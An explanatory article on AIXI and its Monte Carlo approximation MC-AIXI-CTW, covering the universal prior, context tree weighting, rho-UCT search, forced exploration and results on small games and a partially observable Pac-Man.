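# MC-AIXI-CTW and other computable approximations of AIXI: how they work and what they show

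## What is AIXI, and why can it not be run as written?

MC-AIXI-CTW is a computer program that learns by trial and error how to act in an environment it initially knows nothing about. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010; journal version 2011) presented it as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent that no computer can run. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He combined Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which dates from the 1960s, with the standard theory of how to choose actions when the odds are known. Both AIXI and MC-AIXI-CTW belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns from numerical rewards without being told which actions were right.

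### The agent and its environment

In each cycle of interaction, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image or the position on a board) and a reward. Rewards can be rare. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of chess, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The agent's only information about the environment is the history, which is the full record of past actions and percepts.

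Formally, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the action just taken. Later actions cannot change earlier percepts, but the rule is otherwise unrestricted. It may depend on something that happened thousands of cycles ago, whereas much of reinforcement learning assumes that the present state contains all the relevant information. AIXI assumes only that some computer program could generate the environment's behaviour.

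The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible up to a horizon, a fixed number $m$ of cycles ahead.

### The equation

Number the coming cycles from 1 to $m$. AIXI's next action is then

$$\arg\max_{a_1}\sum_{e_1}\;\max_{a_2}\sum_{e_2}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\big[r_1+r_2+\cdots+r_m\big]\;\sum_{q\,\in\,Q}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the action in cycle $i$, $e_i$ is the percept that follows it, and $r_i$ is the reward that percept includes. $Q$ is a set of programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

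The innermost sum runs over programs. Each program is a guess at what the environment is, and it takes a sequence of actions as input and prints a sequence of percepts. The set $Q$ contains only the programs that print exactly the percepts the agent has received so far, followed by the possible future being evaluated. AIXI learns by permanently excluding programs whose output differs from what actually happened, and it needs no other learning rule.

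Each surviving program $q$ has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. This is Solomonoff's universal prior, extended from passive prediction to environments that react to the agent's actions. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the data but gives short ones much more weight, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight. Noisy environments need no special treatment, because each is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones. Veness and colleagues also give a second form of the formula, which sums over probabilistic environments $\rho$ with weights $2^{-K(\rho)}$. Here $K(\rho)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\rho$, is the length of the shortest program that computes $\rho$.

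The square bracket adds up the rewards along one possible future. Outside it, maxima and sums alternate because the agent chooses an action, receives a percept from the environment, and then chooses again based on what it has seen. This calculation, called expectimax, takes the best option at each of the agent's turns and a weighted average at each of the environment's turns.

A toy example shows how the two halves work together. Suppose that only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and that the agent looks one cycle ahead. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so the agent gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the shorter program is right, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives nothing. If the longer one is right, going right gives a reward of 5 and going left gives nothing. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 1.0 for right,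 so AIXI goes right, even though it thinks there is only a 20% chance that going right will be rewarded.

Veness and colleagues call the weighted sum over programs *learning* and the expectimax around it *planning*. Neither can be run as written, each for a different reason, so each needs its own substitute. Planning considers possible futures whose percepts would rule out some of the programs, so it already accounts for what the agent would learn from an action. In principle, AIXI therefore explores exactly when it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up to get it, without a separate rule for exploration.

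### In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI is optimal in the sense that it earns the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote. This is close to true by construction, since the equation picks the actions that maximise that average. AIXI does not earn the highest reward in each individual environment.

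No agent can do best in every environment. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) proves this with a pair of environments called "HeavenHell". In one, a first action of 1 brings full reward forever and a first action of 0 brings no reward ever. The other swaps the two. An agent that does not know which environment it is in must choose a first action, and either choice gets no reward in one of them.

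Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one. But this does not distinguish AIXI from other agents, because Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that every policy, even one that repeats the same action forever, is Pareto optimal in a class of environments this large. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that some choices of universal prior also prevent AIXI from eventually acting optimally in some computable environments.

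The guarantee for the learning half is much better. Write $\mu$ for the true environment and $\xi$ for AIXI's mixture. Let $\mu_k(x)$ and $\xi_k(x)$ be the probabilities that each of them gives, in the light of the history, to percept $x$ in cycle $k$. Whatever the actions, and however many cycles $n$ one counts,

$$\mathbf{E}_{\mu}\Big[\,\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{x}\big(\mu_k(x)-\xi_k(x)\big)^2\,\Big]\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2$$

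The left side is the squared gap between the true and predicted probabilities, summed over all cycles and averaged over what the environment might do. The right side does not grow with $n$, so however long the agent runs, its total expected error stays below a constant, 0.69 times the complexity of the environment.

The proof starts from the fact that the squared error in each cycle is at most the relative entropy between the true and the predicted distribution, a measure of how far apart the two are. Over many cycles these relative entropies add up to the expected logarithm of the ratio between $\mu$ and $\xi$. The mixture $\xi$ contains $\mu$ with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so it assigns the data at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that $\mu$ assigns, and the logarithm is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. The same argument works for any countable class of models, not only the class of all programs,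 with the weight of a good model in place of $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and a penalty if no model in the class is exactly right.

For example, if a 1,000-bit program can describe the environment, the total error is at most about 693. Each cycle in which AIXI gets some percept's probability wrong by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to that total, so the expected number of such cycles is below 70,000, even over an unlimited lifetime.

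Good prediction does not guarantee good action. The bound covers predictions about the actions the agent actually takes, but a planner also needs to know what the other actions would have done. In Hutter's "OnlyOne" example, a lock with a 20-bit combination pays a reward only for the right code. The environment takes little more than 20 bits to describe, so the bound on prediction error is around 14 plus a small constant. Yet any agent may have to try about a million codes before it earns anything. Its prediction error stays low during this search because it correctly predicts that the next code will probably fail. Hutter concludes that no useful bound on an acting agent's mistakes can depend on $K(\mu)$ alone.

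### Why no computer can run it

Computing the sum over programs requires knowing which programs will print a given string of percepts. Running a program sometimes settles this, but one that has run for a billion steps and printed nothing may print the right string at the next step, or never. By Turing's halting theorem, no general procedure can tell which, so the sum cannot be computed.

One can approximate AIXI's weighted sum over programs by running all programs in parallel, a little at a time, and adding each program's weight to a total when it produces the required output. The total rises towards the true value. Hutter noted in 2003 that the resulting choice of action eventually settles on the right one, but that one can never be sure of having reached it, and that convergence is too slow for direct use.

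A quantity is *limit computable* if some program produces a series of guesses that converge on it. Hutter's earlier papers had placed AIXI in this class, but Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the standard definition with an infinite, discounted future lies outside it. One reason is that two actions can have exactly equal value, and no finite amount of computation is guaranteed to reveal this. The other is that the standard definition of value counts only futures in which the percepts never stop. The agent becomes limit computable if it may choose any action within a small margin of the best and value is instead defined step by step. This is enough in practice, because nobody building an approximation expects it to do better than choose a nearly optimal action.

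Planning by expectimax is computable once the probabilities are known, but the computation it needs grows as $|\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{X}|^m$, the number of action–percept pairs raised to the power of the horizon. With two actions and four possible percepts, there are eight pairs per cycle, so looking 10 cycles ahead means considering about a billion futures, and looking 20 ahead means about a billion billion. Even a perfect model of the environment would not reduce the number of futures expectimax has to consider.

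### Approximations before 2010

Hutter made the first attempt at a computable version of AIXI. The obvious shortcut is to keep the mixture but admit only environment programs of at most $l$ bits that run within $t$ steps. This makes the mixture computable but does not shrink the planning tree. Such an agent could be expected, at most, to outperform other agents that plan by brute force, and Hutter observed that a brute-force chess player with a reasonable time limit plays very poorly.

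His time-bounded agent, AIXI*tl*, searches over agents instead of environments. Each candidate is a program that outputs an action and an estimate of future reward in every cycle. AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest estimate, so a program with an inflated estimate could win. To prevent this, AIXI*tl* admits only programs with a formal proof that they never overestimate future reward, as measured by the universal mixture. It finds these proofs in a setup phase by checking every string of a chosen length. In each cycle after that, it runs all admitted programs of at most $l$ bits and stops any that exceeds $t$ steps.

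A theorem shows that AIXI*tl* is at least as good as any agent within the same limits whose estimates can be proved justified by a short enough proof, when agents are ranked by those estimates. The theorem doesn't cover agents that act well but cannot justify their actions with a provable estimate. AIXI*tl*'s computation time per cycle is of order $2^l \cdot t$. A program of 100 bits is about a dozen characters of text, and $2^{100}$ is roughly $10^{30}$. A machine that ran a billion billion such programs every second would need about 40,000 years for one action, and Hutter expected the setup phase to take much longer than the cycles.

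To avoid an exhaustive search, Sergey Pankov proposed a Monte Carlo algorithm (one that relies on random draws) in 2008. It picks programs with probabilities that follow the universal prior, so short programs come up often and the algorithm doesn't have to run every program. Hutter's 2012 survey of the field listed it as a proposal and reported no task that it had learned. If the environment needs a 100-bit program, plain sampling from the prior finds that program about once in $2^{100}$ draws, so the expected number of draws still grows exponentially with the program's length.

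Brute force works if the environment is small enough. In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, Poland and Hutter (2005) had a simplified AIXI play games in which two players repeatedly choose between two moves. They replaced AIXI's universal class of environments with only those opponents whose next move depends on the previous round, for which simple counting gives the exact Bayesian prediction. The agent searched the full tree to a depth of eight rounds, about 65,000 sequences of moves.

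In the Prisoner's Dilemma, betraying the other player always earns a higher reward in the current round, but mutual cooperation earns more over time. The agent quickly learned to cooperate with "tit for tat", an opponent that copies the agent's last move, and with a version that cooperates only after two cooperative moves in a row. It never learned to cooperate with a version that requires three. To discover that three cooperative moves would increase its total reward, the agent must search a deep branch of the tree that has a low probability under its beliefs, and then search exponentially deeper to find enough reward to make up for that low probability. In a related game, Stag Hunt, the agent failed against the two-move opponent at a search depth of eight but succeeded at nine. A rival algorithm that deliberately explored at random succeeded with the three-move opponent, though it learned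 far more slowly.

Hutter later wrote that these experiments confirmed the theoretical optimality claims, as far as such limited experiments can. The failures seem at least as informative. AIXI's equation produces exploration automatically, but computing it in a search tree takes a great deal of work, and cutting the tree short removes exploration first. Poland and Hutter had to give the agent an imaginary large reward for moves whose payoffs it had not yet seen, or it would have explored too little to be interesting.

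Veness and colleagues wrote that AIXI is "by no means an algorithmic solution" to the general reinforcement learning problem, and is best understood as an optimality notion. They compared it to minimax, the principle that a player should choose the move whose worst outcome, against the best replies, is least bad. Nobody computes minimax for a whole game of chess, but for decades the builders of chess programs used it as the ideal that their shortcuts approximated.

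Like minimax, AIXI is an ideal that practical programs approximate. But a computer can work out minimax's exact answer in small cases, such as chess endings with few pieces, so a programmer can check an approximation against it. AIXI's choice cannot be computed even in a tiny environment, because the sum over programs is uncomputable however simple the game. An approximation can therefore be tested only by how much reward it collects. Veness and colleagues kept the equation's division into learning and planning. They replaced the mixture over all programs with a smaller mixture that a computer can average exactly, and the full expectimax tree with one built from sampled futures.

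## How does MC-AIXI-CTW replace the parts of AIXI that cannot be computed?

MC-AIXI-CTW replaces AIXI's sum over all programs with an algorithm called context tree weighting (CTW), and AIXI's full expectimax with a Monte Carlo tree search called ρUCT. In each cycle, the search samples possible futures from the learned model and selects an action. The program takes that action, or sometimes a random one, and then updates the model with the percept it receives. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) still teach this pairing in their textbook on AIXI and its approximations.

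### Prediction suffix trees

*The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) introduced CTW for data compression. CTW predicts a stream of bits one at a time, and the better it predicts them, the less space is needed to store them. MC-AIXI-CTW writes every action, observation and reward as a fixed number of bits, so CTW can predict its history in the same way.

CTW averages over hypotheses called prediction suffix trees. Each tree gives the probability that the next bit is 1 based on the most recent bits, and how many bits it uses depends on what those bits are. In an example from Willems and colleagues, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.1 after a 1, 0.3 after a 1 and then a 0, and 0.5 after two 0s. The tree for this example branches at its root on the last bit, and the branch for 0 splits again on the bit before it. Each path ends in a leaf, which holds one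 probability. When the last bit is 1, the earlier bits make no difference, so there is only one probability to learn for that case instead of several.

The agent doesn't know these probabilities and has to estimate them from counts. If a leaf's context has come up before, with $a$ zeros and $b$ ones following it, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimate of the probability that the next bit is 1 is

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

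This estimate is 1/2 with no data, 3/4 after a single 1, and 0.3 after three 0s and a 1. It never reaches 0 or 1, so no single unexpected bit can permanently rule out a tree. The halves come from a Bayesian calculation with a standard "uninformative" prior over the unknown probability. Multiplying the successive estimates gives the probability of all the bits seen at that leaf. The product doesn't depend on the order of the bits, so each leaf needs to store only its two counts.

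### Averaging over every tree at once

The agent doesn't know the right tree either. CTW gives each tree a starting weight of $2^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ is the length of a code for the tree's shape. The code has a 1 for each node that branches and a 0 for each node that doesn't. Nodes at the maximum depth $D$ cannot branch, so they need no symbol. With $D=3$, the three-rule tree has the code 10100 and a weight of 1/32. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) equivalently describes the weight as the probability of producing the tree by starting with a single node and splitting each node with 50% probability until the depth limit. Trees with many branches therefore start with little weight, just as long programs do in AIXI.

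Willems and colleagues count 677 trees at depth 4, and each further level roughly squares the number. The largest test of MC-AIXI-CTW was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. It used a depth of 96, at which the number of trees has about $10^{28}$ digits.

CTW averages over all of them exactly, using a single data structure called a context tree. This is a full binary tree of depth $D$, with a node for every possible context of up to $D$ bits. Each node counts the zeros and ones that have followed its context. Cutting branches off the context tree can produce any of the suffix trees, so they can all share one set of counts. Each node $n$ also has a weighted probability:

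$$P_w^n=\begin{cases}\mathrm{KT}(a_n,b_n) & \text{if } n \text{ is at depth } D\\[4pt] \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}(a_n,b_n)+\tfrac12\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathrm{KT}(a_n,b_n)$ is the KT probability of all the bits recorded at the node, and $n0$ and $n1$ are its two children. The first term of the sum accounts for the suffix trees that stop at this node, and the second term for those that branch there.

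The saving comes from the product in the second half. A tree that branches at a node combines a subtree on the 0 side with one on the 1 side, and its probability is the product of theirs. Summing these products over all combinations is the same as summing each side separately and multiplying the totals, just as $ac+ad+bc+bd$ equals $(a+b)(c+d)$. With 26 possible subtrees on each side, one multiplication replaces a sum of 676 products. The same factoring applies at every level, so the root's weighted probability is exactly the average over all the trees.

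A new bit changes the counts only along the path from the root to the node that matches the last $D$ bits. CTW therefore updates only $D+1$ nodes per bit, or 97 at depth 96. The time per bit is proportional to $D$, while a direct sum over the trees would take time of order $2^{2^D}$.

### A worked example

Veness and colleagues illustrate the method with a context tree of depth 2 and the history 1001. The first two bits, 1 and 0, serve only as context. No node has any data when the third bit, 0, arrives, so every tree gives it a probability of 1/2, and the root's weighted probability becomes 1/2.

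The fourth bit is 1. The root has now recorded a 0 and then a 1, with a KT probability of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The node for "last bit 0" has recorded the same two bits, since both came after a 0, so its KT probability is also 1/8. Its children separate the two cases. One has recorded only the 0 and the other only the 1, and each has a probability of 1/2. The weighted probability of the "last bit 0" node is therefore 1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/16. The node for "last bit 1" has recorded nothing and has a weighted probability of 1. At the root this gives

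$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac18+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{3}{16}\cdot 1=\tfrac{5}{32}$$

To predict a bit, CTW divides the root's value after that bit by the root's value before it. It had therefore predicted that the fourth bit would be 1 with probability (5/32) ÷ (1/2) = 5/16.

At depth 2 there are only five suffix trees, so it is easy to check the answer by adding them up:

| Suffix tree | Prior weight | Probability of the two bits | Product |
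|---|---|---|---|
| No branches | 1/2 | 1/8 | 4/64 |
| Branches on the last bit only | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Branches again after a 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2/64 |
| Branches again after a 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Branches again after either | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2/64 |

The products add up to 10/64, or 5/32. Dividing each product by this total gives the trees' new weights. The two trees that branch again after a 0 go from 1/8 to 1/5 each, because they gave the fourth bit a higher probability than the others did. The tree with no branches drops from 1/2 to 2/5. CTW learns the structure of the environment entirely through such shifts in weight and never selects a single tree.

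### From bits to percepts

An agent needs to predict what follows its actions, not the actions themselves. MC-AIXI-CTW therefore adds each action's bits to the history as context but leaves them out of the counts it uses for prediction. Otherwise, trees would gain weight for predicting the agent's own actions.

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, a conference paper by Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), presented the first version of the program, which used a single context tree to predict all the bits of a percept. This tree can confuse bits that mean different things, because the same recent bits may come before a wall-sensor bit in one place and a reward bit in another. FAC-CTW, the version in the journal paper, has a separate context tree for each bit of the percept. The tree for bit $i$ has depth $D+i-1$, and its context includes the $i-1$ earlier bits of the same percept,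 so the model can learn that a certain reward goes with a certain observation. The probability of the whole percept is the product of the predictions for its bits.

FAC-CTW uses 24 trees for Pac-Man, one for each bit of a percept. Another solution would be to treat each percept as a single symbol, but this would require about 17 million symbols, and two percepts that differed only in one wall sensor would be as unrelated as any other two.

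An action takes two more bits, so each cycle of Pac-Man adds 26 bits to the history, and a context of 96 bits covers less than four cycles. The model cannot connect a percept with a particular event further back than that. But the time needed to process a cycle doesn't grow as the history gets longer, so the program can run for millions of cycles without slowing down.

### Planning with sampled futures

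ρUCT is an adaptation of UCT, a search algorithm that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006 and that worked well in computer Go. UCT needs to know the state of the environment. ρUCT uses the agent's whole history instead, and draws its imagined percepts from the learned model. It builds a search tree, separate from the context trees, that starts from the present. At decision nodes the agent chooses an action, and at chance nodes the model supplies a percept. Every node stores its number of visits and the average return, meaning the total reward up to the horizon, of the simulations that passed through it.

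Each simulation has four phases. In the selection phase, ρUCT follows the existing tree downwards. At a decision node with history $h$, it takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average return after action $a$, $T$ counts visits, $m$ is the number of cycles left before the horizon, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest possible rewards. The first term favours actions with high average returns, scaled so that it does not depend on the size of the rewards. The second is a bonus for actions with few trials, and the constant $C$ sets its size. The search always selects untried actions first.

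For example, suppose $C$ is 1 and a node has had 100 visits. One action has a scaled average of 0.6 from 90 trials, and another has 0.5 from 10. Their bonuses are about 0.23 and 0.68, so the search tries the second action next, despite its lower average.

When the path leaves the existing tree, the expansion phase adds a node for the new history. In the simulation phase, also called a rollout, the program continues from that node with random actions and sampled percepts until it reaches the horizon. Backpropagation then includes the simulation's return in the average at every node on the path.

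MC-AIXI-CTW replaces expectimax's weighted sums with averages over sampled percepts. It needs no separate step for the maxima. At first, the average at a decision node includes many returns from poor actions, but as the search selects the best action more often, the average moves towards that action's value.

In Pac-Man, full expectimax would have to consider up to $2^{104}$ futures, or about $2\times10^{31}$, to look four cycles ahead. MC-AIXI-CTW instead ran 500 simulations per action.

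### Learning inside a simulation

When ρUCT simulates a future, it has to update the model after every imagined percept, as if the percept were real. Otherwise the search would evaluate actions as if the agent could not learn from what happens next.

Updating the model during the simulation can change which action the agent chooses. For example, suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 or 0 with unknown probability, and another always gives 0.55. The KT estimate for the unknown lever is 0.5, so an agent that looks one cycle ahead chooses the sure 0.55. Over two cycles, the sure lever gives 1.10. But if the agent tries the unknown lever first and gets 1, the estimate rises to 0.75 and the agent pulls it again. If it gets 0, it switches to the sure lever. This plan has an expected reward of 0.5 + ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.55 = 1.15, so trying the unknown lever first is better. If the model stayed fixed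 during the simulation, the same first move would lead to an expected reward of only 1.05, and the agent would never try it.

After each simulation, the program has to remove the simulated percepts from the context trees, or the agent would learn from events that never happened. It does this by going back through the simulated bits in reverse order and undoing each update. Each bit changed only one path of nodes in one tree, so undoing the updates takes about as long as making them did. Copying the trees before every simulation would be slow, and rebuilding them from the full history would get slower as the history grew.

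### What the theory guarantees

The strongest guarantee is for prediction in stationary $n$-Markov environments. In these environments, the next percept depends only on the current action and the last $n$ cycles, and this dependence never changes. Veness and colleagues show that if those $n$ cycles fit within the context depth, FAC-CTW's total expected squared error after $t$ cycles grows no faster than $\log t$, so the average error per cycle goes to zero.

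AIXI's total error stays below a constant, as the first section showed. FAC-CTW's keeps growing because every leaf has to estimate a probability from a finite number of observations, and the estimate is never quite exact. For a one-bit percept and a true tree with $L$ leaves and code length $\Gamma$, the bound after $t \ge L$ cycles works out as

$$\ln 2\,\Big[\,\Gamma+L\big(\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{t}{L}+1\big)\Big]$$

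With 100 leaves, this is at most about 670 after a million cycles and 900 after a hundred million. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of leaves, so an environment that needs millions of leaves may require far more experience than an agent can collect.

A second theorem shows that the squared error in the agent's estimates of future reward grows logarithmically, with a factor of the horizon cubed. The theorem applies to the policy the agent follows, so it does not show that the agent would recognise a better policy it has never tried.

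The claim that the agent eventually acts optimally has weaker support. Veness and colleagues prove that a Bayesian agent's average reward approaches the best possible as its lifetime grows, if the environment is stationary, $n$-Markov and ergodic. Roughly, an agent in an ergodic environment can recover from any mistake, which excludes traps like those in Hutter's "HeavenHell". The proof also requires a countable model class, but FAC-CTW's class is uncountable because the probability at a leaf can be any number between 0 and 1. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their argument "isn't completely rigorous" for this reason, but argue that a very fine grid of probabilities would be countable and behave almost identically.

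That reply seems reasonable, but the theorem also assumes exact planning over the agent's whole remaining life. For its planner, *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* relies on Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof that UCT's estimates converge to the true expectimax values. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that proof incorrect as stated. It treats returns deep in the tree as more independent than they are, since each choice there depends on the results of earlier simulations.

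Shah and colleagues proved convergence for a larger bonus, proportional to $T(h)^{1/4}/T(ha)^{1/2}$, and *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) extended the analysis to actions with random outcomes. MC-AIXI-CTW uses the original logarithmic bonus, so the corrected proof doesn't cover it. This probably matters little in practice, because a result about infinitely many simulations implies almost nothing about a search with 500 simulations. The short horizon is a much bigger departure from the theorem.

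### Forced exploration

AIXI needs no rule for exploration because it plans far enough ahead to account for the reward that new information can later bring. MC-AIXI-CTW also explores through planning, but its horizon in the experiments ranged from 2 to 12 cycles (4 for Pac-Man). As with the unknown lever, the agent tries something uncertain only if the expected benefit arrives within the horizon. Veness and colleagues conclude that the full Bayesian treatment of exploration is intractable unless the horizon is "unrealistically small".

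They therefore made the agent explore at random. In cycle $t$ it takes a random action with probability $\epsilon\gamma^t$, where $\epsilon$ is the starting rate and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. For Pac-Man, the rate was $0.9999\times0.99999^t$, so almost every action was random at first, about 37% were after 100,000 cycles, and fewer than 1% were after about 460,000. They set $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$ separately for each game. In a four-cell maze the rate fell below 1% within 500 cycles, while in noughts and crosses it was still about 37% after a million.

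Random actions give the model data that the planner would not have chosen to collect. They are also wasteful, because the rule that selects them ignores what the agent already knows. The agent is as likely to repeat a familiar mistake as to test something new, and the rule would have the same problem with any other learning algorithm.

More computing power would reduce the need for such a rule but might not remove it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter about agents that never act at random, including AIXI. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then for any margin below 1/4, each such agent has some environment in which it is not guaranteed to eventually stay within that margin of the best achievable value. The agent that Kim and Lee propose takes random actions at a fixed rate forever.

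## How well did MC-AIXI-CTW play Pac-Man and the smaller games, and how far have later versions got?

Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI-CTW on eight small problems and on a partially observable version of Pac-Man. Given a full description of one of the small problems, a computer can easily work out the best way to play it, so the agent's scores can be compared with the optimum. The agent gets no description and has to learn the rules from the bits it receives.

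### The eight small problems

In two of the problems every observation is the same, so the agent must infer its position from its recent moves and rewards. The 1d-maze is a corridor of four cells with a reward of 1 in the third. The 4×4 grid has a reward of 1 in the bottom right corner, and reaching that corner moves the agent to a random cell. If the agent has gone right several times without a reward, it is probably against the right-hand wall and should go down. In the cheese maze, a mouse senses only the walls around its current cell, and several cells look alike.

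In Tiger, one door hides a pot of gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. Listening has a reward of −1 and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door after one report has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. Two reports that agree raise the chance of being right to 97% and the expected reward to 6.7, so the agent does better to listen at least twice. In Extended Tiger, the agent starts on a chair. It can hear the tiger only while seated and must stand up before it can open a door, and the gold has a reward of 30.

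The other three problems are games against programmed opponents. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), the opponent moves at random. Kuhn poker uses only three cards but still involves bluffing. Its opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, which limits the agent to an average of 1/18 of a chip per round.

In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent chooses at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with rock. The agent can then play paper and be certain to win. It can create this opportunity more often by playing scissors in all other rounds, since scissors does as well as any other move against random play and loses to rock a third of the time. This strategy gains an average of 1/3 of a point every 4/3 rounds, or 0.25 points per round.

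### Scores and computing time

The agent learned each problem while taking random actions at a decreasing rate. At various points, Veness and colleagues switched exploration off and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles. They tested two earlier algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in the same way. U-Tree sorts histories into a small number of states and splits a state when a statistical test finds that it mixes histories with different expected rewards. Active-LZ predicts with a method borrowed from Lempel–Ziv data compression and provably becomes optimal in $n$-Markov environments, given unlimited time.

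MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both Active-LZ and U-Tree on all the small problems. Active-LZ learned much more slowly. It has no score for noughts and crosses because it would have to go through every possible percept in every cycle. U-Tree did well on most problems, but its statistical tests limited it to 50,000 cycles in two days of training.

Veness and colleagues wrote their own version of U-Tree, because no reference version was public, and tuned it for each problem. They also chose MC-AIXI-CTW's context depth, horizon and exploration rate for each problem, so the agent had some help from people who knew the games.

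The table shows how much experience and search the agent needed for near-optimal play, and the average reward per cycle it then earned. The last column shows the reward with a simpler planner in place of ρUCT.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Reward with ρUCT | Reward with simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
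| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Simple arithmetic supports the description "near-optimal". The score of 0.25 in rock-paper-scissors equals the best possible average. A win at noughts and crosses gives a reward of 2 and takes at least three moves, so no player could average more than 0.67. In Tiger, an agent that listens until one side is two reports ahead averages about 1.08 per cycle, and the difference from 1.12 is well within the chance variation of a 5,000-cycle test.

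These are large amounts of computation for such small games. Kuhn poker took five million cycles, probably because an advantage of 1/18 of a chip is hard to detect when a player wins or loses one or two chips each round. At a tenth of a second per cycle, five million cycles take almost six days.

The simpler planner also simulates futures with the learned model, but without building a search tree. It tries each possible first action many times, continues every simulation with random moves, and picks the action with the best average. ρUCT never did worse than this, but it made a large difference only in Extended Tiger. There the simpler planner scored −0.97, close to what an agent would score by listening forever. This is probably because it evaluates standing up by simulating random moves afterwards, and a randomly chosen door hides the tiger half the time, so standing up looks like a mistake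 even when the agent knows where the tiger is. Veness and colleagues attribute the small differences elsewhere to their "modest set of test domains", in which an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

### Pac-Man

The Pac-Man maze is a 17×17 grid with four ghosts. The ghosts move at random until Pac-Man is within five steps, then chase him for a short time. Each episode starts with food pellets in about half of the empty cells and ends when a ghost catches Pac-Man or he has eaten all the pellets. The agent receives −1 for each move, −10 for hitting a wall, −50 for being caught, +10 for each pellet and +100 for clearing the maze.

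The agent sees neither the maze nor the positions of the ghosts. Its observation has 16 bits:

- four for walls next to Pac-Man;
- four for ghosts in direct view, one for each direction;
- four for food in direct view, one for each direction;
- three for the smell of food within two, three or four steps;
- one for whether a power pill is active.

Veness and colleagues put the number of underlying states in Pac-Man at $10^{60}$, so planning would be hard even for an agent given the rules. MC-AIXI-CTW's context covers less than four cycles, so it cannot remember which parts of the maze it has cleared, or a ghost that went out of sight five moves ago.

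The trained agent avoided walls, found food with its limited sensors and ran away from ghosts that chased it. It sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby, where its last few percepts contained little to act on. It also hadn't learned to hunt ghosts after eating a power pill, which Veness and colleagues considered its main failing. But their list of rewards has no entry for catching a ghost, so it is unclear how much hunting would have helped.

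MC-AIXI-CTW's average reward in Pac-Man rose with more experience and more simulations per move. Veness and colleagues had chosen the game mainly to test this kind of scaling. But they published no Pac-Man scores for U-Tree or Active-LZ, and nobody knows the best possible score, so we can't tell from the rising rewards how well it played.

The skills the agent did learn need little memory, because avoiding an adjacent wall, approaching visible food and fleeing a visible ghost depend mostly on the current observation.

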